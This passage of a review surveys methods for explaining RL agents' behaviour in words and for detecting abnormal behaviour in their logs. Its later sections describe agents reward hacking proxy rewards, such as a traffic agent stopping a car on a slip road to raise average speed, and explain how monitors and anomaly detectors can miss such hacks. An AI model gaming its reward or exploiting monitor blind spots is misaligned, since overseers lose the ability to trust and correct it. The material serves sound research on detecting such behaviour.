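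GPT-5 scored the explanations, including its own, and one of the researchers checked the scores by hand. To score correctness, GPT-5 compared each explanation with one written by a human. The study therefore measured how closely the models agree with a person about why the spacecraft crashed. An explanation such as "It was tilting too far when it came down" can be correct without explaining why the policy let it tilt. The log records the tilt, but the experiment did not test explanations of why the policy allowed it.

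### Choosing the right tool

No single kind of explanation answers every question about an action, and most people do not know which kind to ask for. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to send each question to a suitable tool. If an operator asks which measurements mattered, the system calculates the contribution of each input. If the operator asks about the expected outcome of the action, it simulates the future and splits the expected return by time and type of reward. It can also answer questions about alternatives, such as why the agent did not do something else. Other researchers have answered such questions from training data.

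Some of these alternatives are vague. An operator may want to know what would have happened if the agent had been more cautious, and a neural network has no setting for caution. TalkToAgent translates such words into a number $\alpha$ and recalculates the actions:

$$a_t^{\text{new}} = a_{t-1}^{\text{new}} + \alpha\left(a_t^{\text{prev}} - a_{t-1}^{\text{new}}\right)$$

Here $a_t^{\text{prev}}$ is what the agent did at time $t$ and $a_t^{\text{new}}$ is what it does in the imagined version. The researchers tested the system on four connected water tanks with two pumps. Suppose a pump was at 4 volts in the imagined version and the agent's next choice was 6. A cautious $\alpha$ of 0.5 would set the pump to 5 volts, and an aggressive $\alpha$ of 1.5 would set it to 7. The system then simulates the tanks to compare the outcomes. The operator can see what caution would have led to, but not why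 the agent wasn't cautious.

Kim and colleagues report that TalkToAgent, using GPT-4.1, matched 96.7 per cent of questions to the right tool. This is a useful test of question understanding, but it does not measure whether the answers were true, and the researchers assessed the written interpretations only qualitatively. TalkToAgent needs much more than a log, including the policy network, a simulator and the code of the reward function. It explains only single actions, and the researchers leave explanations of the whole policy for future work.

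### Testing the explanation on the agent

If the agent is still available, one could settle the engineer's case more directly by changing the state so that all the rooms to the east count as explored, then checking whether it still moves east. This change would remove a Search engineer's reason to go east, but not a Rescue engineer's.

*STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) searches for such changes systematically in environments with discrete states. It finds the connected region of states around the current one in which the agent would take the same action, and the smallest changes to the current state that would make it act differently. The search is exact and queries the policy directly, rather than a tree that could disagree with the agent. The result is a set of states, which someone still has to put into words.

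*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) combines this kind of test with a language model. Its method, FAX, treats a draft explanation as a set of claims. If one claim is that the agent made a stone pickaxe because it wanted iron, FAX can remove the iron from the state and run the policy again. If the agent still makes the pickaxe, FAX rejects the claim and rewrites the explanation. This test can be too strict when an action has more than one sufficient cause. An engineer with rubble in two rooms to the east would still go east if someone removed one heap, even though both heaps were reasons to go. Leave-one-out can miss the influence of repeated training records for the same reason.

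The researchers tested FAX on three policies trained to play Crafter, an open-world game in which the agent gathers materials and makes tools. The policies had learned from different rewards, so one looked for diamonds, one hoarded items and one avoided attacking monsters. To score an explanation, the researchers had a language model derive five predictions from it about what the agent would do in altered states, then ran the policy to see how many came true. A language model without tools gave answers to "why" questions that scored 1.00 for relevance and 0.99 for fluency, but 0.13 for faithfulness. Asking the model to reflect on its draft did not improve faithfulness (0.11), but running the tests on the policy raised it to 0.54.

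The sample is small, with ten "why" questions among 41 scenarios, and the comparison slightly favours FAX because it checks its drafts with the same kind of altered state that the scoring uses. Kim and colleagues also caution that a simple explanation leads to easier predictions than an ambitious one, so the score does not measure the share of statements that are true. Still, unlike the search-and-rescue study, this experiment used learned policies and checked each prediction against the policy's own behaviour. Nearly half of the predictions drawn from FAX's answers to "why" questions failed.

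## Summarising a whole policy in words

A policy summary is meant to show how an agent generally behaves. Without one, someone choosing between two trained versions of a delivery robot would have to read hundreds of explanations of single actions and work out what they had in common. The summary can be a selection of the agent's behaviour, usually as video clips, or a description in words.

### Clips of important moments

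Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, introduced a widely used way of choosing clips. Their algorithm goes through simulated play and keeps the states where the choice of action matters most. It measures the importance of a state as the gap between the agent's action values for the best and the worst action there:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

*I Don't Think So* (2021) gives the example of a car reaching its motorway exit, where driving on would mean a long detour. If taking the exit is worth 10 and driving on is worth 4, the importance is 6. On an empty stretch of road, where staying in lane is worth 10 and changing lanes is worth 9.5, the importance is only 0.5.

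The summary holds a fixed number of states. When a new state is more important than the least important one in the summary, the new state replaces it. The algorithm also stores the steps around each state so viewers can follow what is happening. The most important states can be very similar, so the summary may show nearly the same scene many times. A variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary and replaces that one if the new state is more important. This leaves room for scenes that are less important but different. Amir and Amir found that people judged agents' capabilities better with HIGHLIGHTS than with baseline summaries, and better still with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV.

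The formula needs the agent's action values, so a log of observations and actions is not enough. These values are the agent's own estimates, so if the agent wrongly treats a dangerous state as harmless, the algorithm will tend to leave that state out, although someone looking for faults would want to see it.

A clip shows what the agent did, but viewers must infer what it was responding to and whether it would do the same elsewhere. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2022), in *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, added saliency maps to the clips to try to help viewers do this. They trained three agents to play Ms. Pac-Man. One learned from the normal score, one earned rewards only for eating power pills, and one lost 100 points whenever a ghost ate it. The 133 participants saw clips chosen either at random or by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, with or without saliency maps. They described each agent's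 strategy, picked the objects that mattered most to it, and chose which of two agents they would want to play on their behalf.

The choice of clips mattered more than the maps. Participants who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips were significantly better at picking the important objects than those who saw random clips. Without maps, they were also significantly better at choosing the stronger agent. The maps made no significant difference to any result. Strategy descriptions tended to be best with both HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips and maps, and maps tended to help people with random clips choose the better agent, but neither effect was significant. Most participants did not mention the maps when justifying their answers. One did not know whether to prefer an agent that "looked" around the whole board or one that focused on a small area. This uncertainty is reasonable because a heat map does not show how the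 agent uses the highlighted areas.

### How SySLLM writes a summary

In *From Actions to Words*, Admoni, Hallak and colleagues (2026) use a language model to interpret an agent's behaviour. Their method, SySLLM, first turns the behaviour into text with a *captioner*, a program that describes an observation or an action in words. For example, it might describe the agent as facing a locked door with a key to its left, and then as moving forward. The researchers wrote rule-based captioners for each type of game.

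The captions go into a *textual experience buffer*, a behaviour log in words. Each entry contains the captioned observation, the captioned action, the reward and the episode number (an episode is one full play of the game). A prompt then gives the language model general instructions, a description of the game and its goal, the buffer, and the form the summary should take. The model was GPT-4 Turbo, which is now several generations old.

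If a buffer is too long for the model's context window, the amount of text the model can read at once, SySLLM splits the buffer into parts that fit, summarises each part, and then summarises the summaries. With a 100,000-token window and a 300,000-token buffer, for example, the model would write at least three partial summaries and combine them into one. If the partial summaries were still too long, the method would split and summarise them again.

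A language model writes a different summary each time, so SySLLM generates several candidates and chooses one. An embedding model turns each candidate $T_i$ into a vector $\phi(T_i)$, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. With $K$ candidates, the method calculates their centre $c$ and each candidate's distance from it:

$$c = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\phi(T_i), \qquad d_i = \lVert \phi(T_i) - c \rVert_2$$

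It then ranks the candidates by distance and takes the middle one. In an earlier version of the paper, Admoni, Hallak and colleagues (2025) generated ten candidates and took the fifth closest.

The researchers choose the median candidate rather than the one nearest the centre because summaries near the centre tend to consist of general statements that would fit many situations, while those further out include more details of particular ones. The median is a compromise. This reasoning is plausible, but the distance measures only how unusual a summary is, not how accurate it is. A candidate that mentions a real but rare habit could be as far from the centre as one that mentions an invented habit.

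### Nine agents

The researchers summarised seven agents in MiniGrid, a set of small grid puzzles, and two in Crafter. Three of the MiniGrid agents played Unlock, in which the agent must pick up a key and open a door within 70 steps. A goal-directed agent saw a square of seven by seven cells, a short-sighted agent saw three by three, and a random agent chose every action by chance. The other four each played a different puzzle. All the MiniGrid agents except the random one learned with PPO. In Crafter, a resource-collecting agent learned with DreamerV3, an algorithm that trains a policy inside a learned model of the game, and a second agent acted at random.

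| Agent | Mean reward | Mean steps | Success rate or achievements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlock, goal-directed | 0.73 | 20.25 | 93% |
| Unlock, short-sighted | 0.41 | 44.43 | 77% |
| Unlock, random | 0.00 | 70.00 | 0% |
| Dynamic Obstacles | 0.78 | 17.20 | 100% |
| Lava Gap | 0.90 | 10.82 | 100% |
| Red-Blue Doors | 0.70 | 17.06 | 88% |
| Crossing | 0.67 | 24.80 | 94% |
| Crafter, resource collector | 10.43 | 234.6 | 11.33 achievements |
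| Crafter, random | 1.39 | 164.4 | 2.29 achievements |

GPT-4 Turbo described the goal-directed agent as "averaging 15–25 steps with near-maximal cumulative rewards". The step range is right, since successful episodes took about 16.5 steps on average if the failed ones all lasted the full 70. "Near-maximal" is generous, because successful episodes earned an average reward of about 0.78 and the maximum is close to 1.

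The summaries also distinguished the agents from each other. GPT-4 Turbo's summary correctly described the random Unlock agent as having no clear strategy, although the prompt stated the goal of opening the door. The summary therefore did more than repeat the goal, but it is easy to see that an agent that never opens the door lacks a strategy.

Admoni and colleagues compare each summary's main claim with statistics of this kind, which is a weak test of a claim about strategy. They treat the goal-directed agent's 93 per cent success rate as support for the claim that it turns towards the nearest key or door, but an agent that searched differently could succeed just as often. They also treat the Lava Gap agent's perfect success rate as support for the claim that it "jumps gap consistently". MiniGrid agents can't jump, so this is probably a loose way of saying that the agent walks through the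 gap in the lava, but the success rate could be perfect either way.

Some claims would be easy to test properly. For example, GPT-4 Turbo wrote that the short-sighted agent follows a "right-wall method", moving forward until it meets an obstacle and then turning. One could count how often the agent turns right or left when it reaches a wall.

### Agreement with experts

Six experts, all graduate students who work on reinforcement learning, watched a two-minute video of each agent they were assigned and wrote their own summaries. The study left out one of the nine agents, the random Unlock agent. The researchers split all the summaries into single claims and matched them by hand, giving 1 for a match and 0.5 for a partial match. *Recall* is the share of an expert's claims that also appeared in the SySLLM summary. *Precision* is the share of SySLLM's claims that the experts accepted, including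 claims they had not thought of but agreed with when they read them.

Precision and recall both averaged 0.84. Recall was below 0.8 for three of the eight agents, with a low of 0.687 for the goal-directed agent, and precision was below 0.8 for two. The paper's statement that they were "consistently above 0.8" is therefore not true of the individual agents. The results still show that GPT-4 Turbo noticed most of what trained observers noticed.

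The recall and precision scores are weaker evidence that the summaries are correct. The experts had almost the same instructions as the language model, including a list of things to comment on, which probably increased the overlap. They also watched only two minutes of play, so recall would not fall if a summary left out something rare that they had not seen. Precision could be inflated if people accepted sensible-sounding claims that they would not have made themselves.

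The random Crafter agent is a good test of this, because its policy is known exactly. It chooses among 17 actions with equal probability, so it should choose "noop", which does nothing, about 6 per cent of the time. GPT-4 Turbo described its episodes as having "high frequencies" of noop, and said its crafting attempts failed because it had not learned from past failures. It also called the agent's behaviour predictable, which is true of its poor results but not of its next action. This summary still had the highest precision of all, at 0.929.

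The experts rejected some claims. For example, all three who assessed the Crossing agent rejected the statement that it "frequently checks for walls". MiniGrid has no action for checking, and a log of observations and actions could not show that the agent was checking.

### What readers preferred

In the user study, Admoni and colleagues compared SySLLM with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. They recruited 200 people and excluded eight who failed attention checks or finished implausibly fast, leaving 192 for the analysis. Participants watched two minutes of an agent playing Unlock, then rated SySLLM's written summary and a set of clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. They rated the written summary higher on all eight scales, and 75.5 per cent preferred it.

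The average strength of preference was 5.97 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral, and the researchers interpret this as a strong preference for text. That interpretation is hard to reconcile with the 47 people who preferred the clips. If they had all answered 3 or lower, the average could only just have reached 5.97, and the answers would have been more spread out than the reported standard deviation of 1.44. Participants may instead have rated how strongly they preferred whichever summary they had chosen, so the 75.5 per cent figure is more useful.

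The design of the comparison also favoured text. Everyone had already watched a long video of the agent, so more video could add little. A written description had an obvious advantage on two of the eight scales, which measured whether the summary gave insights that were not apparent from the video and whether people preferred it to just watching the video.

In a second task, participants matched a summary to one of three short videos of different agents. They did better than chance with both kinds of summary, and their accuracy did not differ significantly between the two kinds for any of the three agents. The odds ratios were 0.58, 0.76 and 1.39, so the direction of the difference varied between agents. The study cannot rule out a moderate advantage for either kind of summary. For the short-sighted agent, participants who read the text were significantly more confident than those who watched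 the clips, but not significantly more accurate.

Participants may have preferred the text partly because it offers reasons. One participant noticed the agent turning seemingly random corners and wrote that "The summary explains why". The summary cannot do this reliably, because GPT-4 Turbo had only the log and the description of the game, neither of which contains the agent's reasons. GPT-4 Turbo had to interpret the behaviour, as the participant would have done without the summary.

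### What the summary leaves out

The language model receives only the information that the captioner includes. If the captions describe keys and doors but not the colour of the floor, no summary will mention that the agent avoids blue tiles. Writing captioning rules is manageable in MiniGrid, where the program can read the exact contents of the grid. A robot with a camera would need a vision model to write the captions, and any errors in them would carry over into the summary.

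The description of the game can also mislead the model. If a prompt described the goal of CoinRun as reaching the coin, nothing in a log from the training levels would contradict the assumption that the agent was heading for the coin.

Rare behaviour can disappear at several stages. If an agent does something dangerous in one episode in a hundred, a sample of 50 episodes has a 61 per cent chance of missing it, and a sample of five, as in Crafter, has a 95 per cent chance. If the behaviour is in the sample, any round of summarising can still drop it. In Crafter, the model summarised each episode separately, and the prompt for combining the summaries focused mainly on consistent patterns. Newer models with larger context windows would need fewer rounds, but finding rare events requires a method designed to search for them.

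The full summary of the goal-directed agent, printed in the earlier version by Admoni and colleagues, shows what such a failure can look like. GPT-4 Turbo wrote that there was "no evidence of the agent being stuck". The researchers trained three copies of the agent, which succeeded in 93 per cent of episodes on average. At that rate, 50 episodes would normally include three or four in which the agent used up its 70 steps without opening the door. The chance of none is about 3 per cent, though it is higher if the logged copy was better than average. The summary doesn't describe what happened in any failed episode.

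The same summary refers to 70 episodes, although the researchers logged 50. GPT-4 Turbo may have confused the number of episodes with the maximum number of steps. It also suggested that the agent had a limited range of vision and might do better with a wider one, although this was the agent with the wide view. It wrote almost the same sentence about the short-sighted agent. Because it was prompted to work out the agent's field of vision, it may have given an answer without much evidence.

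Admoni (2026), in *Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents*, acknowledges that the more abstract and fluent an explanation is, the harder it is to tell whether it matches the agent's behaviour. Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, convert written explanations into explicit rules to evaluate them. This can make a summary easier to check, because the rules can predict actions, and one can compare the predictions with what the agent does, ideally in situations that were not in the log.

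### Summarising a team

A team of agents is harder to summarise when each agent has its own policy and sees only its own surroundings, because no single policy contains the team's plan. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) summarises such teams with *Hasse diagrams*, which show the tasks that must come before others and leave the rest unordered.

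Suppose one robot clears rubble and then helps carry a victim, while another puts out a fire and then helps carry the same victim. The algorithm takes each robot's list of completed tasks in turn. It creates a node for every new task, draws an arrow from the robot's previous task, and adds the robot's name to the node if another robot has already done the task. It then removes any arrow that a longer path makes redundant. In the finished diagram, arrows lead from the rubble task and the fire task to the victim task, which is labelled with both robots' names. No arrow connects the rubble and fire tasks, because the robots have no shared clock and their lists do not show which came first.

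Boggess and colleagues prove that the diagram is correct and complete for one episode. *Correct* means that no path puts an agent's tasks in the wrong order, and *complete* means that each agent's full list of tasks appears along some path. SySLLM has no comparable guarantee, but its summaries try to describe much more than the proof covers. The proof concerns the order of tasks and which agents did them, not how or why, and it does not extend to the policy as a whole.

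Each diagram covers only one episode, and in a search-and-rescue game with nine agents and seven tasks, 100 episodes produced 100 different diagrams. The most frequent diagram was suggested as a way to represent future behaviour, but here each diagram occurred only once. The diagrams averaged about eight nodes, compared with 534 for a baseline that draws a separate graph for each agent, but this difference is less impressive because the baseline covered all 100 episodes.

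The researchers also use the diagrams from many episodes to answer questions such as when two agents do a certain task. Each answer is built from sentence templates and separates tasks that must come first from tasks that may need to. With four warehouse robots and 19 tasks, one answer listed 153 possible conditions and no certain ones. The list accurately reflects how loosely the robots coordinate, but few people would find it useful.

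Boggess and colleagues converted the diagrams into tables of who does what and lists of ordering rules, and tested these in a study with 20 participants. The participants correctly answered an average of 4.25 out of 6 questions about the team, significantly more than the 3.1 with the baseline. Their ratings were significantly higher on only one of seven scales, completeness, even though they had learned their scores before giving the ratings. With SySLLM, by contrast, people clearly preferred the text but were not significantly better at identifying the agent.

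## Detecting abnormal behaviour in an agent's record

Summaries tend to leave out rare events, so finding them takes a separate search through the log. Anomaly detectors score each step, episode or policy by how far it departs from some standard of normality, and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The meaning of an alarm depends on the standard, and researchers use the word *anomaly* for at least three different things.

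### Three meanings of "anomaly"

Suppose a self-driving car has to merge from a slip road onto a motorway. It may meet an *unfamiliar state*, such as black ice after training only on dry roads. It may *depart from a trusted policy*, for example by stopping where a human-checked policy would merge. Or it may engage in *reward hacking*, earning its reward in a way the designers did not intend. If the reward is the average speed of all the traffic, a car that stops permanently on the slip road can raise that average, because the many cars on the motorway no longer slow down to let it in.

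Each of these can happen without the others. A car on ice may do what the trusted policy would do, and a car may depart from the trusted policy by merging more smoothly, which is an improvement. When researchers moved the coin in CoinRun, the level was unfamiliar, but the agent kept running to the right as it always had, so comparing its behaviour with earlier runs would have shown little difference.

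*Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) also distinguishes two sources of unfamiliarity. The agent may reach a state it rarely met in training, or it may be in a familiar state where actions now have different effects, as when a car drives on ice that looks like ordinary wet road.

### Comparing an agent with a trusted policy

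In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents to control traffic, set pandemic restrictions, give insulin to a diabetic patient and play the Atari game Riverraid. The agents learned from nine *proxy rewards*, imperfect substitutes for the *true reward* that the designers cared about. Larger networks often earned more proxy reward but less true reward. The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of these it fell suddenly at a certain network size. In the traffic task, for example, small networks merged the cars, while larger ones stopped them. This change could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the small networks, so the researchers proposed using anomaly detectors to look for such changes.

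The Polynomaly benchmark provides a trusted policy and a set of unknown ones. The detector must identify which unknown policies are problematic without access to the true reward. The trusted policy is a small or medium-sized network, because networks of these sizes performed reasonably well without hacking the reward.

The detectors run the unknown policy and compare it with the trusted one at regular intervals (every ten steps in traffic and every step in the pandemic task). Let $P$ be the unknown policy's probabilities for each action in the current state, $Q$ the trusted policy's probabilities in the same state, and $M = \tfrac12(P+Q)$ their average. One measure of the difference is the *Jensen-Shannon divergence*:

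$$\text{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac12 \text{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac12 \text{KL}(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad \text{KL}(P\,\|\,M) = \sum_a P(a)\ln\frac{P(a)}{M(a)}$$

The other is the *Hellinger distance*, which for separate actions is

$$H(P,Q) = \tfrac12\sum_a\left(\sqrt{P(a)}-\sqrt{Q(a)}\right)^2.$$

Textbooks usually call this the squared Hellinger distance. Both measures are 0 when the policies agree completely. When the policies have no action in common, the divergence is about 0.69 and the distance is 1. Suppose the trusted pandemic policy keeps restrictions unchanged with probability 0.8 and tightens them with probability 0.2, while the unknown policy has the two probabilities swapped. The divergence is then about 0.19 and the distance 0.20.

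A detector scores each policy by either the mean or the range (largest minus smallest) of these values. The table shows the results as *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen problematic policy scores higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one, which would be 50 per cent with guessing.

| Task and flaw in the proxy reward | Problematic policies | Mean Jensen-Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
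|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, one cost underweighted | 7 of 10 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging, speed measured only near the merge | 9 of 16 | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging, speed instead of journey time | 7 of 23 | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, one cost underweighted | 9 of 12 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Pandemic, political cost ignored | 6 of 13 | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

No detector works in every task. In the pandemic task, the mean divergence does slightly worse than guessing, while the range of the Hellinger distance does well. This is probably because the larger policy differs mainly in tightening restrictions earlier. A strong disagreement on a few days has little effect on an average over 200 steps, but it can greatly increase the range.

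These percentages rest on very few policies. In the first row, seven problematic and three acceptable policies make 21 pairs, and 81.0 per cent is 17 of them. Pan and colleagues also report each detector's best F-1 score across thresholds. This score combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of problematic policies caught. All three detectors scored 0.824 on the first task, the same as they would by calling every policy problematic. The task was also easier than in practice, because the researchers left out policies they found hard to label.

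This method needs slightly more than an ordinary behaviour log, which records the action the agent took but not the probabilities of the others. With only a log, one could still run the trusted policy on the logged states and calculate the probability it gives to each logged action.

### Comparing outcomes and looking for hacks directly

Two policies can make nearly the same choices and end up in very different places. Suppose they disagree completely at one fork in the road, and agree on the other 269 steps of a journey. The mean Hellinger distance is only 1/270, or about 0.004, although the cars may finish in different towns. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) therefore works with the *occupancy measure*, the discounted share of time that a policy spends taking each action in each state:

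$$\mu_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\left(p_0 + \gamma p_1 + \gamma^2 p_2 + \cdots\right)$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability that the agent is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at time $t$, and the factor $1-\gamma$ makes the shares add up to 1. The evidence for comparing occupancy comes from *Correlated Proxies* (2024), which used both types of comparison to keep agents close to a reference policy during training. In the glucose and pandemic tasks, agents penalised for differences in action probabilities earned no more true reward than the reference policy. The experiment tested ways to prevent reward hacking, but it suggests that detectors should look at where an agent's actions lead as well as the actions themselves.

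*IR³* (2026) tries to infer a reward that would explain how training changed a baseline policy into the final one. If this worked reliably, an investigator could learn what training had encouraged, not only that the policy had changed. The researchers tested this method on language models trained with five known reward models, so that they could compare the inferred reward with the real one.

Other methods look for reward hacking without a trusted policy. In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) built automatic detectors for six types of hacking and analysed 15,247 training episodes in 15 environments, a much larger sample than Polynomaly's 74 policies. They caution that false alarms cause problems and that agents adapt to countermeasures. For language models, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating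 Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) uses a second model to score each answer from 0 to 10 for reward hacking. The prompt instructs this judge not to treat the first model's explanations as faithful, which is sensible because false explanations can be convincing.

Such detectors are hard to evaluate when nobody knows for certain which episodes contain a hack. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) addresses this by building known loopholes into the environment, so that a program can check whether the agent used them. The resulting labels are reliable, but they cover only loopholes that someone thought of.

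### Detecting an unfamiliar environment

A detector can also monitor how the world responds to the agent. Such detectors usually learn to predict what normally happens after each action and flag large prediction errors. *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (Danesh and Fern, 2021) provided early benchmarks and a detector of this kind. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compares a recent version, ACTI-Forward, with more complicated methods and recommends ACTI-Forward.

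The first step is to train a small neural network $f$ on 30 normal episodes. Given the state $s_t$ and the action $a_t$, it predicts how the state will change. The prediction error is

$$e_t = (s_{t+1}-s_t) - f(s_t,a_t).$$

The method treats normal errors as following a bell curve with covariance $\Sigma$, a matrix that describes how large the errors in each quantity usually are and how they vary together. The surprise at step $t$ is the negative log probability density of the observed change:

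$$i_t = \tfrac12\, e_t^\top \Sigma^{-1} e_t + \text{constant}$$

An error therefore counts for more in a quantity that the network usually predicts well.

Some parts of an episode are harder to predict than others, such as the moment a spacecraft touches down. The second step uses another 20 normal episodes to find the mean $\mu(t)$ and standard deviation $\sigma(t)$ of the surprise at each time step. The method then calculates how unusual the surprise is for that moment, and averages the result over the last 20 steps:

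$$z_t = \frac{|i_t-\mu(t)|}{\sigma(t)}, \qquad S_t = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{j=0}^{19} z_{t-j}$$

Suppose the surprise at step 300 is normally 4, with a standard deviation of 2, and this time it is 10, so $z$ is 3. If $z$ was 0.8 on each of the previous 19 steps, the score is only 0.91, so an isolated glitch barely raises it. A fault that keeps $z$ at 3 raises the score to 3 within 20 steps.

The last step sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores from another 20 normal episodes, so about 5 per cent of normal steps will raise an alarm.

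The researchers tested 15 detectors in six simulated environments, with ten trained policies in each. The main results cover four faults: noisy sensors, sensors that drop out, a sudden shift in the readings, and an actuator (such as an engine or a joint motor) that sticks. The researchers compared the scores after the start of each fault to those at the same time steps in a matching fault-free episode, because scores drift even when nothing is wrong. When they pretended that a fault had begun partway through a normal episode, eight of the 15 detectors appeared to detect it.

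The researchers had set out to test ACTI, a detector that adds a second network to predict the previous state from the next one. They hoped that comparing the two predictions would cancel out ordinary difficulty. ACTI had the highest AUROC of the 15 detectors, at 95.8 per cent, compared with 91.7 per cent for PEDM, a well-known detector that uses several prediction networks. But ACTI-Forward, which leaves out the backward network, raised its alarms about two steps sooner, and its AUROC was not significantly different. The backward network therefore added no measurable benefit, though without this comparison the researchers would probably have credited it with ACTI's good result.

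ACTI outperformed PEDM most on the mildest faults, scoring 92.3 per cent against 82.7. Delayed sensor readings were much harder to detect, with an AUROC of around 68 per cent in the two environments where the researchers could test them, because each delayed reading looks normal by itself. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) reports that two simple statistics can match or beat detectors that need about 600 times as much computation. Mittag and colleagues did not include DEEDEE in their comparison, so it is unclear whether ACTI or DEEDEE is better.

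The choice of threshold can matter as much as the choice of detector. An earlier study of a simulated lunar lander, *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), set PEDM's threshold at the highest score it gave to any normal step in a held-out sample. PEDM then took an average of 272 steps to raise an alarm, out of a possible 334. With the 95th-percentile threshold in the newer study, it took 12.5. The environments and faults differed, but the earlier study's stricter threshold probably accounts for much of the gap.

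ACTI's average delay of 11 steps is also less impressive than it sounds, because an alarm that went off at random on 5 per cent of steps would take about 20 steps on average to follow a fault. Some of the quick detections could therefore be false alarms that happened to come just after a fault, although false alarms tend to cluster in practice, which makes such coincidences less frequent.

Prashant and colleagues set their threshold by *conformal prediction*, which ranks each new error against a sample of errors from normal steps. This can limit how often normal steps raise an alarm, provided that future normal steps resemble the sample. The researchers claim that it guarantees a certain rate of detection, but it cannot limit how many faults the detector misses, because the sample contains no faults.

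### Why most alarms may be false

Suppose a log has 1,000,000 steps, of which 10 are abnormal. A detector catches 90 per cent of the abnormal steps and raises false alarms on 0.1 per cent of the normal ones. It raises 9 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so about 0.9 per cent of the alarms are real. A person who spent a minute on each alarm would need about 17 hours to check them all.

In general, if a share $p$ of steps is abnormal, $h$ is the share of these that the detector catches, and $f$ is the share of normal steps that raise an alarm, then

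$$\text{share of alarms that are real} = \frac{p\,h}{p\,h + (1-p)\,f}.$$

When $p$ is tiny, the result depends mostly on $f$:

| False alarm rate on normal steps | False alarms | True alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50,000 | 9 | 0.02% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9 | 0.9% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 9 | 47% |

The top row uses the false alarm rate from the ACTI experiment. The row is consistent with the experiment's AUROC of 95.8 per cent, because AUROC does not depend on how rare anomalies are. The same problem occurs in computer security. Lecture slides from UBC (2012) use similar numbers, with a million audit records a day and one or two intrusions that leave about ten records each. They also quote the security researcher Axelsson's observation that people intuitively tend to ignore the base rate, which is how common an event is.

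Benchmarks can hide the problem. In Polynomaly, 38 of the 74 policies are problematic, so even if a detector flagged policies at random, about half of its flags would be correct.

Faults that last for several steps are easier to find, because the detector can require several alarms in a row. In the example, requiring two in a row would leave only about one false alarm if errors on neighbouring steps were independent. They rarely are, so the requirement would still help, but by less than this. A difficult landing can produce a run of bad predictions, and averaging over 20 steps makes neighbouring scores even more alike.

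Another way to reduce the work is to sort the alarms afterwards. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) describes a robot monitor that first flags anything unusual and then picks out the anomalies that endanger the task. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) treats any large departure from normal movement as a failure. This is simpler, but it may label a robot as failing when it is doing its job well, such as when it reaches around an unexpected cup.

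### What an alarm explains

An investigator can use an alarm to find where an agent's behaviour departed from normal, but not why. In the lunar lander study, the best detector of a stuck engine control measured only how rare each state was, without using the agent's actions. It had an AUROC of 91.9 per cent because the fault soon sent the spacecraft into unusual positions. Mittag and colleagues warn against reading this as a diagnosis of the engine fault. Other faults could also have put the spacecraft in those positions, and the main log recorded the action the policy commanded, not the one the engine carried out.

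One could also use ACTI-Forward to check which quantities the network predicted badly. For example, a large error in the tilt but not in the height would narrow down the possible causes, although someone would still have to find the right one.

A detector that monitors how the world responds can also miss reward hacking. When the car stops on the slip road, a network that receives the braking action as input will correctly predict that the car stays where it is, so the detector finds nothing abnormal. Mittag and colleagues tested a score for unusual combinations of state and action, which could in principle catch this behaviour. It ranked tenth of the 15 detectors, and adding it to ACTI brought no improvement. But their test included only faults that affected sensors, actuators or the environment, not the policy, so the score may be more useful for detecting reward hacking than it was for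 these faults.

### Baselines for agents that outperform them

Comparing a policy with a trusted one shows whether the two would act differently, but not which is right. In the pandemic task, the larger policy tightened restrictions early and kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues saw a problem because their true reward included a political penalty for acting before the public could see signs of illness. Without that penalty, the same behaviour would have been an improvement, but its distance from the trusted policy would have been the same.

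The more capable an agent is than its baseline, the more often it will depart from the baseline for good reasons, and each of these departures could cause a false alarm. Comparing results instead of actions can miss real exploits. Under the definition in *Correlated Proxies*, reward hacking occurs only if the agent earns less true reward than the reference policy, so the definition would not cover an agent that exploits a loophole but still does better than a weak reference.

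Baselines can also come from other sources. *IR³* uses the language model as it was before reinforcement learning, which is easy to obtain but may be much less capable than the final model. The robot monitor that sorts its alarms learns from expert demonstrations, so it only works for tasks that experts can demonstrate. *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies* (2025) records the trained policy under normal conditions and flags images that differ too much from these recordings. This baseline is as capable as the agent, but any bad habit the agent already had counts as normal. If the recordings showed the car stopping on the slip road every time, the detector would be more likely to raise an alarm when the car merged than when it stopped.

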